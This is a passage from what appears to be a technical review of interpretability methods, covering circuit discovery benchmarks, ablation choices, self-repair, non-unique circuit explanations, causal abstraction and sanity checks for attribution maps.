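Attribution patching on connections did far better than chance in every case, and the version that applies Integrated Gradients to the inputs was the best method overall. Mask optimisation, which learns which connections it can switch off, was also competitive. It scored 0.03 on indirect objects for both GPT-2 and Qwen, but there is less evidence for it because it needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

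Patching each connection exactly did not reliably beat the estimates. It had the best CMD score for GPT-2 on names (0.02) but scored 0.49 for Qwen, where attribution patching with Integrated Gradients scored 0.03. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain this. They also point out that the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together.

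*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on names, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with Integrated Gradients. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to the next. Its CMD scores were among the best on most tasks, but its score of 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions was worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

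A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favor the correct answer more strongly, on average, than the full network does. This can be useful for finding helpful parts, but if the aim is to explain the network, it is a mismatch between the circuits and the network. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method with Matryoshka Attribution and finds that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR on MIB comes from this overshooting.

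Other results from 2026 also favour attribution. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which replaces the gradients in attribution patching with rules from LRP. With Llama, RelP had the best CMD score on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a different approach scores about as well as attribution patching.

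### Locating variables

The second track of MIB uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find where a model stores a known variable. It adds a task about the country, continent and language of cities. Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing activations into features:

- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the activations that make the interchanges succeed.
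- A learned mask selects individual neurons, here meaning single numbers in an activation vector.
- The same kind of mask selects features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.
- The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector.

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers.

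| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Gemma | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, easy science, Llama | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carry, Llama | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| Carry, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS usually came first, as expected, because it learns its features from the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons overall, even though researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful units. This result concerns variables that the experimenters had already named, so it doesn't rule out that autoencoders help people notice variables they hadn't thought of.

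The results for the carry are hard to interpret. Gemma's were at chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. A failed interchange refutes the proposed match between a variable and some features, but the model could still use the algorithm elsewhere. In the 2025 competition, one team used non-linear features to improve on the scores in this track.

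### What the benchmark adds to the case for attribution

The circuit results are the best evidence so far that attribution can help with mechanistic claims. Gradient-based methods, including a form of Integrated Gradients, identified connections that could preserve a model's behaviour when the experimenters patched nearly everything else. Unlike pixel-deletion scores, these tests changed the model's internal parts, so they bear directly on claim 3.

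The results don't validate input-removal benchmarks, because Mueller and colleagues didn't check whether the methods that best rank pixels or words also find the best circuits. A circuit that scores well could still work differently from how a researcher thinks, because CPR and CMD measure only whether its output matches the full network's. Rival circuits may also pass the same test. The variable track tests what parts represent, and the results there were more mixed.

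### The choice of ablation changes the score

Removing parts inside the network raises the same problems with replacement values and unfamiliar inputs. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of transformer circuits and components and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated parts or connections, which words they did this at, which replacement values they used, and in which direction they ablated.

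They then re-tested the indirect-object circuit under several procedures. The original 87% came from mean ablation of whole parts at specific word positions. The score changed as follows:

- It was substantially higher when they ablated connections instead of parts. For connections at specific positions, the median was well over 100%, although this procedure best matches how Wang and colleagues described the circuit.
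- It was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole parts.
- It was lower when they ablated at every word position.
- It rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean.

The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the network and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The individual scores for the indirect-object circuit varied widely, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 100% can therefore combine sentences on which the circuit overshoots with others on which it fails.

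Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines what the circuit has to explain. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out.

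Earlier researchers had scored three circuit-finding methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, then compared all three with the circuit defined by resample ablation. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly, so the apparent mistakes came at least partly from scoring the methods against a circuit defined by a different kind of ablation.

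A method's score on MIB can depend on the ablation it uses to find the circuit. Attribution patching scored 0.03 for GPT-2 on the names task when it used paired inputs, but 0.28 when it used mean values. The benchmark ablates with paired inputs, and Mueller and colleagues say this gives an advantage to methods that do the same. Using the same kind of input throughout makes the comparison between methods consistent, but the ranking may not hold for other kinds of ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, still lists the choice of ablation as an obstacle to comparing papers, since each codebase has its own built-in ablation and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

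A realistic replacement value can also create an unrealistic combination with the values of other units. In the network that outputs the larger of x and 0.9x, an experimenter might patch the first unit with its value for x = 0 while the input is 10. The units then have values of 0 and 9, which no single input can produce.

### When other parts compensate

Researchers call it self-repair when other parts of a network make up for an ablated one. In that network, the second unit makes up for nearly all of the effect of ablating the first.

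In GPT-2 too, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. They called these "backup name movers" and included them in the circuit. The small drop correctly showed that the model could work without the original name movers, but it was a poor measure of what those heads did in the intact model.

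This is the same problem as in the film review with both "superb" and "excellent", but inside the network, and the remedy is similar. The completeness and minimality criteria involve ablating subsets of parts together. An experimenter can also measure a head's direct contribution to the output in the intact run, where no other part is compensating for an ablation.

Compensation can also make gradients misleading. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among words, so giving less to one word means giving more to others. If a head attends to "superb" and "excellent" and gets the same information from both, a slight shift from one to the other doesn't change its output. The gradient for either word's attention score is therefore zero, even though the head depends on at least one of them. Zhang and Wang cite earlier work showing that this redistribution biases gradient-based estimates.

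### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Zhang and Wang measured how far attribution patching departs from activation patching, which it is meant to estimate. For the five parts with the largest true effects, they divided the average error by the range of true effects. The result was between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task.

They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections had focused on the curvature of the patched part, meaning how quickly its slope changes. But the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using the patched part's curvature to correct the estimates made them much worse.

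Their remedy adds the next term of the approximation:

Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H contains the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. Suppose M is simply a², and a patch raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so plain attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and the total is exactly right. In a real network, higher-order terms remain, and splitting the patch into several smaller steps reduces them.

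The table shows the error before and after correction. In the factual recall tasks, the altered input had one word replaced by a random one.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

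The correction nearly solved the problem for some models on the indirect-object task. It helped much less with factual recall, where the error stayed between 32% and 64% for all five models even with five steps. For Pythia, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error.

These errors can change which parts end up in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept the top 20 from attribution patching would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Most heads were less affected, and plain attribution patching still found 95% of the top 20 on this task.

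Zhang and Wang also give a warning sign that doesn't require activation patching. They divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and distrust estimates with a high ratio. In one test with Pythia, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The ratio is therefore suitable for deciding which estimates to check again.

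A perfect correction would reproduce the results of patching each part separately. It would therefore have the same limits as those results, including any effects of self-repair, and wouldn't show how the parts act together.

### Why the test should use the original network

Some methods replace parts of a network to make it easier to analyse. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this with FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. It replaces some of the model's layers with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret, and freezes the attention pattern at its values for a given prompt. It also stores whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce and adds it back, so the replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt. *DifFRACT* then uses the replacement to graph how features influence one another.

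Testing such a graph by switching off a feature in the replacement would mostly check the calculation, because the graph describes the replacement. It could also mislead. In Olah's absolute value example, switching off the unit that had memorised a data point would change the transcoder's output on that point, which would seem to confirm a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. Frozen attention causes a similar problem, because it stops the replacement from showing how removing a feature can change which words the original model attends to.

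Mazur and colleagues therefore ran their ablations in the original model. For each of 86 graphs, they took these steps:

1. Choose the 30 features with the most influence on the other features in the graph.
2. Subtract one feature's contribution from the output of the original layer.
3. Run the rest of the original model and record how much each of the other 29 features changes.
4. Repeat this for all 30 features, and compare the sizes of the changes with those that the graph predicts.

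The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature in the image part of the model and 0.55 for those that explain one in the text part. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. *Circuit Tracing* reports an average of 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The graphs therefore contain information about the original network, but many of their predictions are in the wrong order. The test also ignores signs, so a graph can score well by predicting a large increase where a large decrease occurred. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they are not a representative sample.

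They also tested whether the graphs help to change the images. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt specifies a white one. Suppressing a "red" feature along with three others chosen from its graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 36.2% without any intervention. Suppressing it with three features chosen because they tend to be active at the same time worked almost as well, at 76.7%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%, according to one annotator who didn't know which method produced each image. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, that gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

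## When rival explanations pass the same tests

Even if a circuit preserves a network's behaviour when an experimenter ablates everything else, other circuits might too. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the tests researchers have run. A high score doesn't make it identifiable if rivals also pass.

A test that several circuits pass is still useful, because it rules out the circuits that fail. Suppose a researcher lists 40 circuits, thinks each is equally likely to be the right one, and finds that 10 pass a test. The probability that each of those 10 is right rises from 2.5% to 10%, so each is still probably wrong. A researcher who tests only one circuit and sees it pass doesn't know how many others would have passed.

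### Two circuits for one function

The XOR function is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This network computes it in two ways at once:

output = [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)] + [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

An output above ½ counts as "true". The two units in the first bracket count the ones and cancel the result if there are two. The two units in the second bracket measure how far apart the inputs are. The table shows the results of keeping only one pair of units and setting the other pair to zero.

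| Input | Full network | Counting units only | Comparing units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, false | 0, false | 0, false |
| (0, 1) | 2, true | 1, true | 1, true |
| (1, 0) | 2, true | 1, true | 1, true |
| (1, 1) | 0, false | 0, false | 0, false |
| (0, 2) | 2, true | 0, false | 2, true |
| (1, 2) | 0, false | −1, false | 1, true |

Both circuits are perfect on the four ordinary inputs, although they use different algorithms. Unusual inputs don't settle which circuit is right, because the comparing units match the full network at (0, 2) and the counting units match it at (1, 2).

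In this case each circuit is only half of the mechanism, and the completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit would reject both. If the experimenter ablates the counting units, the full network still gets XOR right, but the counting circuit has no units left to compute it. A stricter test can therefore rule out some rival explanations, but it may not rule out all of them.

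### Searching every candidate

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) as the most systematic demonstration of the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both usual strategies: finding a circuit and then working out its algorithm, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

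Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits made no errors, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed interchange tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A unit that is active only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if "active" stands for true, and NAND (the opposite of AND) if it stands for false. If we also adjust how we read the next unit, the two accounts describe the same steps under different labels. The disagreement is more serious when two explanations propose circuits made of different units, because they predict different effects from removing a unit.

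The 2026 series "Which Circuit is it?", whose fourth part is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, examines one such disagreement in a small network with two hidden layers, trained on XOR with noise added to the inputs. Tests of every subcircuit found several that were perfect on the four ordinary inputs. Choosing the one with the fewest connections didn't settle the disagreement, because different circuits tied for the fewest.

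The researchers narrowed the field to two candidates and compared their outputs with the full network's on new inputs. With noisy inputs, one candidate matched the full network's true-or-false answer more often, but on one of the four inputs the other seemed to follow its numerical output more closely. Scaling the inputs up, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), didn't distinguish the candidates either. When the researchers trained another network with almost no noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on scaled inputs.

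They next changed the values of internal units. If a unit was part of a candidate, they made the same change in the candidate and in the full network and compared the effects. Changing a unit that the candidate left out should have had little effect on the full network's answer.

| Units changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the candidate | One candidate followed the full network slightly better | Most candidates passed |
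| Outside the candidate | Little effect, so both passed | Every candidate failed |

The extreme values inside the candidates were probably uninformative because the network's non-linear rule flattens large numbers, leaving all the circuits in much the same state. The failures in the last cell show that units left out of both candidates could still change the answer, so neither candidate contains everything that can affect it.

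One candidate came out ahead on average, which had not happened when the researchers compared outputs alone. But they thought the gap was too small to declare that candidate the right explanation, and the fourth part of the series treats the whole subcircuit as a single component to try to get a clearer answer. The network had a handful of units, a known function and a complete list of candidates, advantages that nobody has with a large language model.

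### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target. The words in a prompt came either from one of four bands, based on how often words appear in the model's training data, or from a mixture of the bands.

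The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and discards each one whose ablation barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a lot, mostly because repeating the search gave different results. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had on average 36.6% of their combined connections in common, and two from the same band had only 38.5%. The differences between bands are therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

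Makou and colleagues next tested whether connections that ACDC selected for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those selected for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Across the five models, the share that carried over ranged from 81% to 97%. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, it ranged from 94% to 99%.

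They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence for a shared mechanism because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. They don't show that the earlier layers computed it the same way across bands.

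Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure doesn't by itself show a difference in mechanism. The same tests can detect a difference in mechanism, as they did in small transformers that had learned two separate routes to an answer. But the circuits consist of connections between whole components, and the researchers didn't look for differences at particular word positions or among the features inside a component.

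The results also show that more rival explanations pass when the test is lenient. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the algorithm discarded. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so a circuit that lacks most of the connections it needs can look nearly complete.

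### Different settings that lead to different accounts

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file compatible accounts of that logic. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "John bought flowers for". The study varied analysts' choices such as the ablation method, the metric, the prompts and the threshold for circuit size, with every option taken from a published implementation.

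Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components are involved. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where n_c is the number of combinations that lead to statement c, and N is the total. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and involves few. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined connections in common.

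Much of this variation reflects size, since the circuits had anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers dominate, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. The metric was the most influential single choice, but requiring everyone to use the same one still left the flip rate for the original statements at 59.4%.

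The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often analysts would contradict each other about the same question. Two of the four metrics were sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a circuit that is sufficient to produce an answer can differ from one whose removal destroys that answer. A mechanism that runs through both early and late layers could also lead to either of the two common statements, depending on which part of it a circuit contains. But a regulator who received only one of these statements could not tell that it was partial.

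### Every subset of a neuron group

For each of a set of two-step questions, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose a group of 12 neurons that changes a model's answer and tested all 4,096 of its subsets. One such question is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz set the neurons to the values they take on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

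| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the full group flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, so the chosen groups matter. But the full group was rarely necessary, and the last row shows that researchers who found one small subset could easily have found a completely different one.

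These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the intermediate step. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test.

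Two separate subsets of neurons could each flip a model's answer simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose intervening on any one of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 5, any six neurons flip the answer, and so do the other six. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so finding two separate subsets doesn't imply that the model has two separate mechanisms. Yavuz found that adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets well, although the combined effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum.

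### Whether the alternatives are interchangeable

Makou and colleagues and Mahale draw opposite conclusions from their circuits. If the alternatives are interchangeable, an analyst can pick any of them and describe the same mechanism. Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, and measures this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

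κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On 60.3% of examples, pairs of Mahale's circuits agreed about whether the model's answer was right. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have agreed on about 59.7%, so kappa is only 0.015.

This is partly because many of these circuits barely do the task. A third of the combinations produced circuits with only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even though accuracy reached 95%, so weak circuits can't be the whole explanation.

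The circuits that Makou and colleagues found might not pass this test either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but these rates don't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. Circuits averaged 88% accuracy in one model and 96% in another. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits would still agree 79% of the time at 88% accuracy and 92% of the time at 96% accuracy.

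A low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, though. Ablation disturbs a circuit, and if the disturbance varies from run to run, two copies of the same circuit could fail on different examples. Testing one circuit twice with different replacement values would show how well the two runs agree. If their kappa were also close to zero, we could infer little about mechanisms from Mahale's result.

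Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and, for their main results, kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. When Makou and colleagues tried attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, the resulting circuits for the largest model were 2% accurate at the size where ACDC's were 88% accurate. Circuits from different methods are therefore not generally interchangeable at a given size, even for the copying task. Both results could be right, since repeated runs of one method may give equivalent circuits even if different methods do not.

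Yavuz's subsets are interchangeable in a narrower sense, since each can flip the same answer. For the Lion King question, Yavuz let Qwen3 write out its answer with each of four four-neuron subsets, and it wrote "Simba" every time. But all four subsets shared two neurons, and Yavuz identified the non-overlapping alternatives only from the logits.

### A substitute that memorises

Some rival explanations reproduce a network's outputs but use a different mechanism. Olah's transcoder matched the outputs of a layer that computes absolute values, but it memorised a repeated data point that the layer treats like any other. The mathematics shows why training favoured the wrong mechanism.

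The layer has many inputs and computes each output separately, as yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). The repeated point is p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). For this point, the layer has three active units, one for each input that isn't zero. The transcoder can produce the same output with a single unit that contributes

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the unit's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, and it writes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is exactly right. Training rewards a transcoder for keeping few units active, so one unit beats three. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of two quantities, how often the point recurs and how strong the pressure for few active units is.

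The outputs match at p, but not when one input changes slightly. The table shows the first three outputs, assuming the memorising unit is the only active one in the transcoder.

| First three inputs | Layer | Memorising unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each input. At p, the layer's Jacobian for these inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising unit's Jacobian consists entirely of ones. Olah added a penalty to the transcoder's training for the difference between the two:

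penalty = ‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 in the example. Calculating full Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model, so Olah estimated the penalty by multiplying both matrices by random vectors and comparing the results. The penalty removed the memorising unit, but the units for the three inputs were still slightly off.

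Olah doesn't present this as a complete solution. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with units that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the sensitivities but add little to the output. Real models also seem to spread one feature over several neurons that represent other features too. This blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

Comparing Jacobians also can't distinguish every pair of mechanisms. Networks A and B, for example, have the same derivatives for positive inputs. The method works in Olah's example because the memorising unit gives the right output at one point but not around it.

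### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a rule for finding an algorithm's variable in a network's activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose causal abstraction, the general theory of such matches between algorithms and networks, as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Distributed alignment search uses a linear rule, which looks for directions in the activations. The theory doesn't require the rule to be linear, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function.

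They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
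- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the proof works because the rule can identify the network's input from its activations and look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the rule can write in whatever activations make the rest of the network produce the answer that the algorithm predicts. The interchange test then succeeds, but this shows only that the rule is powerful enough to do the algorithm's computation itself.

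The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names in the sentence. With a flexible non-linear rule, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, a rule with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear rule came close to perfect only when training was complete.

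In a further test, the flexible rules had low accuracy on sentences containing names that were not in the rules' training data. The rules had probably learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a variable for the order of any two names.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a short post, raises a related problem that arises without a complicated rule. Suppose a model's output depends on one input and ignores another, but the two are always equal in the data. An explanation that credits the ignored input can then satisfy the formal definition of a causal abstraction, even though it makes wrong predictions when the inputs differ. A commenter suggests that such an explanation should state that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The author replies that this would make its predictions correct but still wouldn't make it a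 good account of the mechanism.

### Ways to narrow the field

Sometimes the choice between rival explanations doesn't matter. Someone who only wants to change an answer from "Scar" to "Simba" can use any subset of neurons that does so. Two circuits that agree on every input a user will ever provide predict the output on those inputs equally well. The choice does matter to someone who wants to remove a behaviour completely, because deleting one subset may leave another that can do the same job.

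When the choice between explanations matters, a better test can sometimes decide it. In an earlier experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons might have held information about the particular city or supplied a constant signal that the model needs for every question. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, which favours the constant-signal explanation.

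Limiting the kinds of explanation researchers consider also reduces the number of rivals. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply if the rule has to be linear, and they recommend that limit when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear rule would miss that information. Even linear rules sometimes had a higher interchange accuracy than the model's accuracy on the task, so the rules may have been supplying part of the answer. When researchers don't know how a network stores a variable, they may have to weigh a rule's accuracy against its complexity, according to Sutter and colleagues, who know of no principled way to do this.

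Preferring simple explanations has a similar weakness, because a trained network may not use the simplest mechanism. In Olah's example, the pressure to keep few units active produced the false mechanism. Olah therefore separates whether an explanation captures the true mechanism from whether it does so in the simplest way, and considers the first question more important.

Researchers can also report what the explanations that pass have in common. In the copying task, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The connections common to all five conditions included most of a mechanism that earlier researchers had described. In that mechanism, some attention heads record which word came before each position, and others use that record to find where the current word appeared earlier and copy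 the word that followed it. The evidence supports a claim about those heads much better than a claim that any one of the 75 circuits is the circuit for copying.

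## Checking methods against known mechanisms, random networks and new predictions

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 produces a name, so researchers have no correct answer to check an explanation against. They can instead run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or on a network whose mechanism they built themselves. They can also use the explanation to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

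### Replacing the weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some attribution maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all. They proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random ones, and compute the map for the same image again.
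3. Do the same for the layer before it, and carry on until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network, because a network with a different fault would get the same map.

A second version of the test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps don't explain how the images relate to their labels.

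Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, so it failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the original and randomised signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which carries features of the image into the map.

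### Objections to the weight-randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the weight-randomisation test with a removal test on three ImageNet classifiers. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat input gradients and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, although Guided Backprop had done worse than all of the gradient methods on the randomisation test.

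This could mean that a removal benchmark can give a high score to a map that mostly traces the object in the picture, whatever the network has learned. Binder and colleagues instead blame the randomisation test, for two reasons.

The first is that noise passes it. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have an expected covariance of zero. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005, so the maps count as almost completely different, which is the result the test rewards. Input gradients are noisy in deep networks, and this may account for part of their success.

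The second is that a correct map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to the river behind a kingfisher, the river can't affect the output, and a correct map gives it zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose ten units have activations of 3, ten others have activations of 1, and all twenty feed a unit with random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's matches or exceeds it only about 10% of the time.

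Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with its original scores.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which does badly on the test, but their point about noise still holds.

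Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a method might highlight the digit for both a random network and a trained one, and be right about both. They made tasks in which the maps for random and trained networks should differ. In one, each image was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed on this task. The evidence is mainly example maps that readers judge by eye, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop doesn't always ignore the weights.

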